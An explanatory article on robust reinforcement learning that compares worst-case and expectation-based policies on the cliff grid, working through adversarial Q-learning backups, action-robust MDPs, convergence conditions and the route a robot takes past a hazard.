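# Worst-case and expectation-based policies in reinforcement learning near hazards

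## Reinforcement learning, hazards, and two ways to score a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, helicopters and the control of chemical processes. Training normally aims for the highest average reward over many attempts, but an agent with a high average can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Where one mistake may wreck the machine, some researchers instead train the agent for bad cases by having it learn against an adversary that interferes with it.

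A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, and the two aims give two kinds of policy. An *expectation-based policy* maximises the average result under the conditions the learner assumes. A *worst-case policy* maximises the result against an adversary of stated strength. The two may act alike far from any danger, but they can act differently beside a cliff edge or an obstacle, where the worst-case policy's caution may lower its result on every run without an adversary.

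### A robot on a grid

A wheeled robot has to cross a floor of square cells. Its *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are up, down, left and right. After each action it lands in a new state and receives a *reward*, which may be negative. For example, a reward of −1 per step penalizes extra steps. This setup is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there.

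The *return* is the total reward of a run, with later rewards scaled down by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value at $\gamma = 0.9$, while every reward counts in full at $\gamma = 1$.

On a slippery floor, the same policy earns different returns on different runs, so the *value* of a state is the mean return from that state onwards. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the mean return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. A robot that knew the action values of the best policy would need no map, because it could choose the action with the highest value in each cell.

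It has to learn those numbers from experience, one step at a time. The robot was in $s$, took $a$, received $r$ and landed in $s'$. A *backup* is the update that revises $Q(s,a)$ in the light of the reward and the value of what follows. In Q-learning, a standard method, the backup is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. The estimate moves part of the way towards a target, which consists of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next cell. SARSA, a close relative, has the same form but puts the action that the robot really takes next in place of the best one. In the terms of Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, SARSA's target comes from the policy in use, while Q-learning's comes from a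 separate rule that always picks the maximum.

This matters because the robot can't always take the action it rates best while it is learning. It has to try other actions to find out how good they are. The usual method is random exploration, in which the robot moves at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$, often 0.1.

### The cliff grid

The standard test bed for these questions is a grid 4 cells high and 12 wide. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, and its goal is the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Every step earns a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which earns −100 and sends the robot back to the start. The run then continues until the robot reaches the goal. The grid itself has no randomness, and rewards are not discounted. The quickest crossing takes 13 moves, for a return of −13.

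Versions of the task differ, which matters when comparing figures from different papers. The teaching notebook *Q-Learning* also uses a 4 by 12 grid, but its robot starts in the upper left corner and a fall ends the run.

The standard grid shows how Q-learning and SARSA differ. Suppose the robot moves right along the row just above the cliff and lands in a cell five moves from the goal. If it made no mistakes after its next move, the correct action values in that cell would be −5 for right, −7 for up, −7 for left, and −113 for down, since a fall gives a reward of −100 and the robot must start the 13-move crossing again. Q-learning uses the highest of these values, so its target for the move just made is −1 − 5 = −6. SARSA uses the value of whichever action the robot takes next. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four directions, the robot randomly steps down on one move in forty, and SARSA's target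 averages −8.8. SARSA's values near the edge therefore include the risk of the robot's own random moves, which is why the two methods can settle on different paths.

### Three measures of safety

A *hazardous state* is one that brings a large loss or ends the task in failure, such as a cliff cell or a fallen robot. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call these error states and give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the term to states that end the run with damage or injury. The cliff cells of the standard grid don't quite fit that definition, because the robot restarts unharmed and the −100 reward stands in for the damage. García and Fernández also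 point out that an agent learning by random exploration has to enter a bad state before it can mark it as bad, which for a real helicopter means crashing.

How safe a policy looks depends on the measure, and people often confuse three measures. The first is the average return. The second is the probability of entering a hazardous state, which Geibel and Wysotzki call the policy's risk. This probability depends only on whether the accident happens, not on what else the run earned. The third is the worst-case return, the lowest return that can occur.

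*Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) gives an example in which average return and worst-case return favour different policies, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces it. Policy $\pi$ earns $311 + 2\gamma$ on average but can earn as little as $44 + 2\gamma$, while policy $\mu$ earns $310 + 2\gamma$ every time. The average return of $\pi$ is therefore 1 point higher than that of $\mu$, but its worst-case return is 266 points lower. Most people would probably choose $\mu$, but a learner that maximises average return will always choose $\pi$.

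The worst case is not always the better guide to danger, because a careful policy and a reckless one can have the same worst outcome. Geibel and Wysotzki built a 6 by 6 grid with error states along the left and bottom edges. One goal is right beside the error states, and the other is in the far corner. Each move goes astray with probability 0.21. The robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Enough stray moves can take the robot into an error state from anywhere on this grid, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero, however careful it is.

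Geibel and Wysotzki set a limit of 0.13 on the probability of an accident. The policy that maximised average return had a mean value of 0.46, but it exceeded the limit from two cells near the edges. The policy that minimised risk stayed within the limit from every ordinary cell, partly by heading for the more distant goal, and its mean value was 0.442, about 4% lower. The variance of returns was not a reliable measure of accident risk, because a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals.

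A designer can include a hazard in the average return by attaching a penalty to it. On the cliff grid, one fall counts as much as a hundred ordinary steps. Geibel and Wysotzki show that when return and risk share a discount factor, trading one off against the other is equivalent to adding a fixed negative reward for entering an error state. They object that a penalty leaves the probability of an accident unknown. They also think it inappropriate to measure an explosion that may kill people on the same scale as a plant's yield.

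On the cliff grid, worst-case return means little unless we specify how much the adversary can do. A fall doesn't end the run and rewards aren't discounted, so an adversary with full control could keep sending the robot over the edge forever, and the return would have no lower bound.

Research on interference with actions therefore gives the adversary a limited strength, written $\kappa$ here. In some models $\kappa$ is the probability that the adversary replaces the agent's action with one of its own, and in others it is the adversary's share in a blend of the two actions. At $\kappa = 0$ there is no adversary. In the replacement model, the score is still an average over the random moments when the adversary takes control, but the action it then takes is the worst possible. This is much milder than planning for the single worst run, but harsher than random error of the same frequency. Beside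 the cliff, an explorer with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ steps over the edge by chance one time in forty, while an adversary with $\kappa = 0.1$ could cause an immediate fall one time in ten.

### What the adversary can touch

An adversary can interfere with the robot in several ways. It can change the *action*, so that the policy chooses to move right but the robot moves down. This difference between the action chosen and the action carried out is called an action perturbation. The adversary can also change the *observation*, so that the robot observes its position as one row further from the cliff than it is and steps off. Or it can change the *dynamics*, the rules by which actions lead to new states, for instance by making the floor more slippery, adding weight to the robot or pushing it.

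The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) further divides the dynamics group into methods that let the adversary choose the transition probabilities from a permitted set and methods that let it apply outside forces. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* is in the second group. It treats both modelling errors and differences between training and test conditions, such as a change in friction or mass, as extra forces on the system. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* handles several kinds of perturbation at once, deriving a separate worst case for states, actions, observations and model parameters.

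In a physical machine, different kinds of interference can overlap. Pushing on a joint may have the same effect as changing the torque its motor applies, so a policy that can withstand one may well withstand the other, but this needs to be tested. We can't count on such an overlap when the fault is in a sensor. The subject here is interference with actions, so results from studies of observations, forces or transition probabilities are labelled, because they apply only by analogy.

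### Where worst-case learning came from

In 1994, Heger complained that most work in the field took for granted that policies should be judged by their average outcome, although decision theorists had long known this could be treacherous. He proposed the minimax criterion, under which the best policy is the one with the smallest worst-case cost, and a counterpart to Q-learning that finds such policies. His 1996 paper, *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, distinguished tasks by these two criteria. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* called the minimax criterion "typically too restrictive", and in 2003 Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm on a cliff grid with random disturbances and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. García and Fernández's survey describes Gaskett's alternative, a pessimistic Q-learning that mixes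 the best and the worst next action in adjustable proportions. Even with an equal mixture, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's algorithm, although the agent now sometimes reached the goal.

A separate line of work came from control engineering, where engineers had used H-infinity methods since the 1980s to design controllers that minimise a system's sensitivity to the worst possible disturbance. Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning as a game between an actor, which controls the system, and a "disturber", which pushes against it and is penalised according to the size of its push. The experiments in an earlier conference version tested changed dynamics rather than altered actions. Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller and an ordinary one in simulation to swing a 1 kg pendulum upright, then tripled the weight and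 raised the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3. The robust controller still managed the task and the ordinary one failed, but the ordinary one needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. The experiment shows a trade-off between robustness to changed dynamics and performance on the original system, though only for one task and one altered pendulum.

The game is still used. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies it to a quadrotor, with one player minimising a cost and the other maximising it. Klima and colleagues, who see their method as close to both Gaskett's and Morimoto and Doya's, changed the model of the opponent. The actor and disturber no longer act simultaneously, and only one controls the system at any time. The backup directly includes the probability of an attack, so the agent can prepare for attacks it has never encountered in training.

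## How an adversary over actions enters the learning rule

The Q-learning target uses the value of the best action in the next cell, which makes sense only if the robot will be the one choosing there. Klima and colleagues allow for the possibility that it won't be. With probability $\kappa$ an adversary takes over in the next cell and carries out the action with the lowest value, so the target becomes

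$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\kappa)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \kappa \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the value of the next cell. Its first term is the value of the robot's best action there, weighted by the probability that the robot keeps control, and its second term is the value of the worst action, weighted by the probability of an attack. The rest of the backup is unchanged.

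At $\kappa = 0$, the second term vanishes, leaving plain Q-learning. At $\kappa = 1$, the first term vanishes, and the action values describe a robot that chooses one move and then permanently loses control. This setting is of little use because the robot has no later decisions to plan for. In experiments where $\kappa$ equalled the true attack probability, Klima and colleagues tested probabilities between 0.001 and 0.2.

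The value of the next cell can also be written as $\max Q - \kappa\,(\max Q - \min Q)$, which is the Q-learning value minus $\kappa$ times the gap between the best and worst actions. The gap is small on open floor, where a wrong move wastes a step or two, and about a hundred beside the cliff. A single value of $\kappa$ therefore makes the robot pessimistic mainly where one wrong action can lose a lot of reward, and the designer doesn't have to mark the dangerous cells in advance.

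### One backup beside the cliff

Suppose the robot moves right and lands in a cell at the cliff edge, with no discounting. Its current estimates for the next action are −10 for right, −12 for up, −12 for left and −110 for down. The value of the cell depends on who will choose the next move:

| Who chooses the next move | Calculation | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, always | best of the four values | −10 |
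| The robot 90% of the time, uniform chance 10% | 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−36) | −12.6 |
| The robot 90% of the time, an adversary 10% | 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−110) | −20 |

The −36 is the average of the four values. Adding the reward of −1 for the move just made gives the three targets, −11, −13.6 and −21. Because only one random move in four goes over the edge, about 38% of the robot's moves would have to be random to lower the value as much as an adversary that controls 10% of them.

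Expected SARSA with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would also use the random case, since it averages over all the actions the exploring robot might take next instead of using only the one it takes. Klima and colleagues added an adversary to this variant of SARSA too. At $\kappa = 0.1$ the cell is then worth 0.9 × (−12.6) + 0.1 × (−110), or about −22.3, because the robot allows for both its own random moves and attacks.

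A lower target can change the robot's decision one move earlier. Suppose it could have moved up instead of right, into a cell where the best action is worth −12 and the worst, a step back down to the edge, is worth −21. Under Q-learning, moving right is worth −11 and moving up is worth −13, so the robot keeps to the edge. With $\kappa = 0.1$, moving right is worth −21 and moving up is worth −13.9, so the robot moves up. These are estimates at one moment in training. As learning continues, the values of later cells drop too, so the hazard also affects cells from which no single move could cause a fall.

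### The same backup from a two-player game

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, start from a game and arrive at the same formula. In their *probabilistic action-robust MDP*, an agent with policy $\pi$ and an adversary with policy $\bar\pi$ share control of one body. In each state the executed action comes from a mixture of the two:

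$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \kappa\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

The value of the agent's policy is its average discounted return against the adversary that makes this average lowest. The best policy has the highest value.

If the agent picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, the average reward is $(1-\kappa)\,r(s,a) + \kappa\,r(s,b)$. The probabilities of the next state split in the same way. No term contains both $a$ and $b$, so the agent can maximise its part while the adversary minimises the other, and neither has to guess what the other will do. If $Q(s,a)$ stands for the reward plus the discounted value of what follows once $a$ has been carried out, the value of a state is

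$$V(s) = (1-\kappa)\max_a Q(s,a) + \kappa\min_b Q(s,b)$$

This is the expression in square brackets in the learning rule. With a finite set of actions, Tessler and colleagues' game and Klima and colleagues' rule therefore have the same optimal values. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove the same equation for runs with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step, after which no reward remains.

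Because the two choices separate, the agent never needs to randomise. Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action in a given state, is optimal. The agent also loses nothing by revealing its policy in advance, since the adversary's best action in a state would be the same whether or not it knew the policy.

The separation also means that the risk of an attack on the current move doesn't affect what the robot chooses now. If the adversary takes over, the robot's choice isn't carried out, so the loss is the same whatever it chose. The risk of future attacks does affect the choice, because the robot's action determines where it will be when they come. A robot already at the edge can't protect itself from an immediate push, but it can move away before a later one.

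A designer who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can solve the game without trial and error. Tessler and colleagues hold the adversary fixed and compute the agent's best policy against it. They then change the adversary so that in every state it picks the action with the lowest value under the current pair of policies, and repeat both steps. The first adversary is arbitrary and usually too weak, so the values start too high and come down with each round. The error after each round is at most $\gamma$ times the error before it.

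A softer version moves the adversary only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its new policy, and guarantees a factor of $1 - \lambda(1-\gamma)$ per round. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 0.99 instead of 0.9. Tessler and colleagues expect this slower version to tolerate errors better, but leave the analysis to later work. They base their neural-network methods on it. Liu and colleagues point out that the exact procedure has to solve a complete decision problem in every round, so it doesn't suit a robot that knows neither the rewards nor the transitions.

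### Gaskett's rule

Gaskett's pessimistic Q-learning of 2003, as García and Fernández write it out, puts the same weighted average in the target, with a parameter $\beta$ in place of Klima and colleagues' $\kappa$. Gaskett's $\beta$ sets a compromise between optimism and pessimism, and the designer has no basis outside the algorithm for choosing it. But $\kappa$ is the probability of losing control, which a designer might estimate from a record of faults. If $\beta$ is read as that probability too, the equal mixture that turned out so pessimistic in Gaskett's experiments corresponds to an adversary that makes half of all moves, and the cell in the example above would be worth −60.

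García and Fernández describe $\beta = 1$ as the minimax algorithm, meaning Heger's counterpart to Q-learning, but the formulas they print are different. Heger's is

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big)$$

Heger's rule uses the value of the robot's best next action but the worst outcome of chance, because its estimates can fall after bad luck but never rise. On a grid with no randomness, each action has only one outcome, so the rule ends with the same values as Q-learning if its estimates start high enough. Gaskett's rule at $\beta = 1$ instead values each action as if every later action will be the worst one available, which on the cliff grid means falling off the cliff repeatedly.

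### Learning about attacks without being attacked

The robot can learn all this without being attacked during training, because an attack changes who picks the action but not the action's consequences. If an adversary moves the robot down from the edge, the robot falls just as it would if it had chosen to step down, and the table already has an entry for that. The robot looks up the lowest entry for the next cell, and the designer supplies $\kappa$.

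In an earlier paper, Klima, Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls (2018) described their method as model-free with respect to the dynamics of the task but model-based with respect to control. The robot learns from experience what its actions do, but it is given the probability of losing control.

The state could instead record who has control. This would double the number of states, and the robot would learn about attacks by experiencing them, as it learns about everything else. Klima and colleagues avoid this by putting the probability of an attack into the backup. Liu and colleagues take a middle course by training in a simulator without outside interference and having the algorithm itself carry out an adversarial action with probability $\kappa$.

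The robot still has to fall, perhaps many times, before it learns that the step down is worth −110. Every step on this grid has a negative reward, so if the table starts at zero, an untried action has a higher value than any action the robot has tried, and the minimum does not select it.

The designer also has to decide what kind of interference to plan for. Klima and colleagues' general rule allows any list of controllers $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, including the robot's own policy, where controller $i$ has control in state $s$ with probability $p_i(s)$:

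$$V^{\kappa}(s) = \sum_{i} p_i(s) \sum_a \sigma_i(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

The learning rule can also use a controller other than a worst-case attacker. Someone more worried about faulty motors than sabotage could choose one that moves at random, which gives the −12.6 in the example. The probabilities may also vary by state, for instance if a radio link is weaker in one corner of the floor. For a robot that two agents steer together, Klima and colleagues assume that an attack hits only one agent at a time, and they give each a probability of $\kappa/2$ of being attacked.

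### Why the values settle, and where the proof stops

Each new target depends on other estimates, so it isn't obvious that the action values converge. They do if every round of backups brings any two tables of these values closer together.

Take two tables that differ by at most $d$ in any entry. The highest values they give for a cell can't differ by more than $d$, and neither can the lowest. For the weighted average, the difference is at most

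$$(1-\kappa)\,d + \kappa\,d = d$$

Mathematicians call an operation with this property a *non-expansion*. The backup then multiplies the result by $\gamma$ and adds the reward, which cancels out because it is the same for both tables. After a full round, the tables therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$, which makes the backup a *contraction*. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference of 10 falls to at most 9 after one round and about 3.5 after ten. All starting tables approach the same final table, the only one the backup leaves unchanged.

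A learning robot updates one entry at a time, from whichever next state it reaches, instead of carrying out full rounds. Klima and colleagues handle this with a general theorem of Szepesvári and Littman, which requires the non-expansion property, bounded rewards, and a finite number of states and actions. For every action in every state, the step sizes must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. In practice, the robot has to keep trying every action in every state, with steps that shrink fast enough for random errors to die away.

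Under these conditions, the rule converges with probability one to the worst-case values for the fixed $\kappa$ the designer chose. If $\kappa$ shrinks to zero during training, the rule converges to the ordinary Q-learning values, because the deduction for attacks disappears. The proof for the Expected SARSA version at a fixed $\kappa$ also requires a fixed exploration rate. Klima and colleagues suspect that this version would still converge if exploration gradually stopped, but leave the question open.

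None of this covers their own experiments, which use $\gamma = 1$. Without discounting, two tables that differ by $d$ may still differ by $d$ after a round, so the argument no longer shows that they approach each other. In some tasks they don't. For example, if a cell's only action earns nothing and leads back to the same cell, any value satisfies the undiscounted backup.

The cliff grid has no zero-reward loops of this kind, since every step has a reward of −1 or lower. Its worst-case values are also finite for any $\kappa$ below 1. The goal is never more than 14 moves away, so at $\kappa = 0.1$ a robot that heads for it always has at least a 23% chance of arriving before the next attack, however many attacks came before. The robot therefore reaches the goal eventually, after a finite number of moves on average. This makes convergence plausible, but a proof would need an argument for tasks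 that run until they reach a goal. Liu and colleagues' theorem needs no discounting, but it doesn't provide that argument because it covers only runs whose length is fixed in advance.

The experiments also keep the step size constant, which the proof doesn't allow. This probably matters less, because on a grid without randomness the same move from a given cell always leads to the same next cell, so the adversarial version of Q-learning has no random errors to average out.

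Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much experience an agent needs to plan for an adversary when runs have a fixed length. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run, their algorithm comes within $\delta$ of the best worst-case value after on the order of $SAH^3/\delta^2$ runs, ignoring logarithmic factors and provided that $\delta$ is small. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a lower limit of the same order. In the published version, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude that robustness of this kind comes "without additional complexity costs". This conclusion applies to how the bound grows with the size of the problem, and a particular robot on a particular grid may still learn faster or slower than it would without an adversary.

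### When the adversary's action blends with the agent's

A motor command is a number on a continuous scale, and interference can shift the command without replacing it. Tessler and colleagues' second model, the *noisy action-robust MDP*, describes this case. If the agent picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, the executed action is always

$$(1-\kappa)\,a + \kappa\,b$$

In this model, any blend of two permitted actions must also be permitted. Motor torques meet this condition, but moves on a grid don't, since there is no move halfway between up and left.

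The same $\kappa$ has different effects in the two models. Suppose torques run from −1 to 1, the agent asks for 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.1. In the probabilistic model, the motor delivers 0.5 with probability 0.9, and otherwise the adversary chooses the torque, which may be −1. In the noisy model, the adversary can shift every action, but the motor always delivers between 0.35 and 0.55. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic adversary to a sudden shove, and the noisy one to a constant force, such as the extra weight when a robot is heavier than expected. An agent can partly make up for a constant force, for example by asking for 0.67 to get 0.5 against a steady −1, but its actions have no effect while the probabilistic adversary is in control.

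In the noisy model, the best policy may have to randomise. For example, a task might have a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the absolute value of the executed action. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the executed action is the average of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$. For any fixed $a$, the adversary can choose $b = -a$, which makes the average zero. Every deterministic policy therefore has a worst-case reward of 0.

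Now let the agent flip a fair coin between −1 and 1. Against any $b$, its average reward is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1+b}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{1-b}{2} = \tfrac12$$

An adversary that pushes towards 1 reduces the reward when the coin gives −1 but raises it by the same amount when the coin gives 1. No policy can guarantee more than 0.5, because an adversary that always plays 0 halves any action the agent takes. The coin helps only if the adversary has to act before seeing the result, since otherwise it would cancel the agent's action again.

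Tessler and colleagues prove the general point using the square of the executed action as the reward. With this reward, the gap exists even for a weak adversary. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the coin flip guarantees 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best fixed action.

In the probabilistic model, flipping a coin wouldn't help the agent, because the adversary can only replace the agent's action, not cancel it. With the absolute-value reward and $\kappa = 0.5$, an agent that always plays 1 earns 1 whenever it has control and at least 0 when it doesn't, which guarantees an average of 0.5.

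The noisy model also makes the backup harder to compute. The value of a state becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{\mu}\min_{b}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\,Q\big(s,\,(1-\kappa)a + \kappa b\big)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the agent's actions. Both players' choices now sit inside the same $Q$, so the expression doesn't separate into a maximum and a minimum, and each backup has to solve a small game. Discounting still makes this backup a contraction, so the game has a single well-defined value. But Tessler and colleagues' gradient method for the adversary has a convergence proof only in the probabilistic model. Their neural-network version uses deterministic policies in both models, and they describe it as a heuristic for the noisy one.

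### The probabilistic model as a robust MDP

Planning for a bad adversary is closely related to planning for a bad model of the world. In a *robust MDP*, the designer doesn't know the exact transition probabilities but can name a set $\mathcal{P}$ that contains them. The best policy is the one with the highest average return under the worst member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R]$$

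Tessler and colleagues show that the probabilistic model is a special case. Suppose the robot always keeps control, but the world sometimes misreads it. With probability $1-\kappa$ the world responds to the robot's action $a$, and with probability $\kappa$ it responds as if the robot had done $b$:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\kappa)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \kappa\,P(s' \mid s,b)$$

The reward is a mixture of the same kind, with the same $b$. Choosing one $b$, or a random mixture of several, for each state gives one possible world, and the set contains every such world. The choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another. Researchers call such a set *rectangular*, and this property allows a backup to find the worst case one state at a time.

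The set also contains milder worlds, because the adversary can pick the action the robot would have picked anyway. A policy's worst-case value at $\kappa = 0.1$ is therefore a guaranteed minimum for its average return under any interference, malicious or not, that takes over with a probability of at most 10% in each state. The guarantee holds only for exact values, because estimates from unfinished training may be too high.

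The main attraction of Tessler and colleagues' approach is that the designer only has to specify the single number $\kappa$. A robust MDP needs an uncertainty set, and they point out that it is often unclear where that set should come from. In return, they accept that their approach can't handle every kind of worst-case perturbation, because the adversary can only make the robot do things it could have done itself.

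Other robust methods define the set as the models within some distance of an estimated one. *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) lists Q-learning algorithms for sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and one for a set based on the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

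Suppose the robot in the cliff grid is in the second row above the cliff and moves right. An adversary over actions can at worst push it down one row, to the edge, and would need a second takeover to make it fall. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.1 cells allows a worst case in which 5% of the probability shifts two cells, directly into the cliff. At any $\kappa$, the action model leaves out a floor so slippery that the robot may slide two cells at once. It also leaves out a faulty position sensor or a cliff that is wider than in training, unless one of the robot's own actions happens to have the same effect.

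The basic model also doesn't capture lasting faults, because the chance of a takeover at each step is independent of what happened on the step before. A jammed motor would produce many takeovers in a row, but at $\kappa = 0.1$ a run of ten has a probability of one in ten billion, so the policy is hardly adapted to it. A designer could add the condition of the motor to the state and make the probability of losing control depend on it, as Klima and colleagues' general rule permits. The robot would then need to detect a jam, and the designer would need to estimate how long a jam lasts.

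## Which route each policy takes past a hazard

Each backup changes one estimate, but the robot's route depends on all of them. The cliff grid is small enough to work out that route by hand. The robot has three sensible ways across. If it goes up one cell and then right along the cliff edge, it reaches the goal in 13 moves. The row above takes 15 moves, and the top row takes 17. Each move subtracts 1 point, so with perfect control the edge route scores 2 points more than the next one.

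### When the detour pays

On the edge route, the robot passes through ten cells directly above the cliff. An adversary that takes over in any of them can make the robot fall by moving it down. The robot then loses 100 points and its progress toward the goal. In the first cell it was 11 moves from the goal, and after the fall it is 13 moves away, so the total loss is 102 points. In the last cell it was 2 moves away, so the total loss is 111 points. The average over the ten cells is about 106.

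If the adversary takes over each move with probability $\kappa$, the average loss from these falls is roughly

$$\kappa\,(102 + 103 + \dots + 111) = 1065\,\kappa$$

Taking the row above avoids nearly all of this loss but adds 2 moves. The detour is therefore better once $1065\,\kappa$ exceeds 2, which means a $\kappa$ above about 0.002, or one takeover in roughly 500 moves.

This approximation counts at most one takeover per run, which is reasonable at $\kappa = 0.002$ because a 13-move run then has only about a 0.03% chance of two or more. It also ignores takeovers that only waste a move or two. Including those on both routes raises the threshold from 0.00188 to 0.00192. A move right from the start cell also goes into the cliff, but every route begins there, so this doesn't affect the comparison.

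The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for other hazards:

$$\kappa^* \approx \frac{\text{extra cost of the detour}}{\text{exposed cells avoided} \times \text{average cost of a fall}}$$

The threshold depends on the numbers the designer chooses as much as on the method. With a penalty of 10 instead of 100, it would be about 0.012. Doubling the cliff's length would roughly halve the threshold.

One row higher, a direct fall takes two takeovers in a row. The chance of that is $\kappa^2$, so the average loss is roughly $1100\,\kappa^2$, which is less than a hundredth of a point at $\kappa = 0.002$. From the top row, a direct fall takes three takeovers in a row. The table adds the average loss from such falls to the number of moves:

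| Route | Takeovers in a row for a fall | Cost at κ = 0.001 | Cost at κ = 0.01 | Cost at κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge, 13 moves | 1 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 66.3 |
| One row higher, 15 moves | 2 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Top row, 17 moves | 3 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

The best route runs along the edge when $\kappa$ is 0.001, along the row above when it is 0.01, and along the top row when it is 0.05. The switch to the top row comes at a $\kappa$ of about 0.04. The figure of 66.3 is too low, because at that strength the robot would often fall more than once before reaching the goal.

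Each extra row away from the cliff multiplies the risk of a direct fall by about $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is small, the risk almost disappears within a row or two. When $\kappa$ is 0.5, as in the equal mixture that Gaskett tried, each row only halves the risk, so the robot has reason to stay far away. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) describe in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* how psychologists have used this effect to model anxiety. In these models, the weight on the worst next action represents a belief that later attempts at avoidance will fail. When the weight is high, fear spreads to situations far from the threat. This doesn't happen with an ordinary Q-learner, because it calculates its values as if it can still avoid the danger later.

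### Random slips can lead to the same route

Suppose there is no adversary, but the robot moves in a random direction with probability $p$. Only one direction in four leads off the edge, so the average loss from falls on the edge route is about $1065\,p/4$. The detour is better on average once $p$ exceeds 0.0075. Counting wasted moves as well raises this threshold to 0.0077, about four times the threshold for an adversary.

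A planner that maximises the average return under these slips will therefore take the detour too, if its model includes enough noise. With 2% random slips in the model, for example, the expectation-based policy avoids the edge, while a worst-case policy trained at $\kappa = 0.001$ stays on it. The route depends on what each planner assumes about how its actions will be executed, so we can't identify the kind of planner from a cautious route alone.

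The factor of four is specific to this grid. On a narrow ridge with a drop on both sides, two of the four moves cause a fall, so the factor is two. For a robot with twelve moves, one of them fatal, the factor is twelve. Random slips become a weaker substitute for an adversary as the number of harmless actions grows, because more of the slips do no damage.

### Why SARSA avoids the edge

The textbook experiment that introduced this grid compared Q-learning with SARSA, and both robots explored at random on 10% of moves. As Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) recall in *Viability of Future Actions*, Q-learning learned the efficient route along the edge and SARSA learned a safer one. Neither algorithm is a worst-case method, since neither backup contains a minimum. The routes differ because the two backups include different slips.

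Q-learning computes its target as if the slip probability were zero, so the edge route has the highest value. SARSA's target includes the robot's own random moves, so its values reflect a slip probability of 0.1. This is about thirteen times the threshold, so the detour has the higher value.

Q-learning's values are correct for a robot that has stopped exploring. While the robot is still exploring, it sometimes slips on the edge route, and falls lower its score by roughly 27 points per run on average. SARSA takes the detour, which lowers the score by 2 points but avoids most of that loss. If the designer gradually reduces exploration below about 0.8% of moves, the edge becomes the better route for SARSA as well. A worst-case policy with a fixed $\kappa$ above the threshold keeps to the detour even if exploration stops, because its backup still includes the minimum.

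In practice, SARSA's route is less predictable than this calculation suggests. Klima and colleagues found that it learned different paths with different step sizes, and that it converged too slowly or not at all. They attribute this partly to its higher variance, which is plausible on this grid. SARSA's target contains a single sampled action, so at a step size of 0.1, one random step over the edge lowers an estimate by about 10 points, five times the reward lost by taking the detour. The estimate then needs many ordinary moves to recover. Expected SARSA, which averages over the possible next actions, reached the same result at every step size Klima and colleagues tested.

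### A reward for keeping options open

Massiani and colleagues give another example of caution without an adversary. They add an entropy bonus to the average return. *Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and a number called the temperature, $\alpha$, sets the size of the bonus. Designers usually add this bonus to encourage exploration, but Massiani and colleagues study its effect on the best policy once learning is complete.

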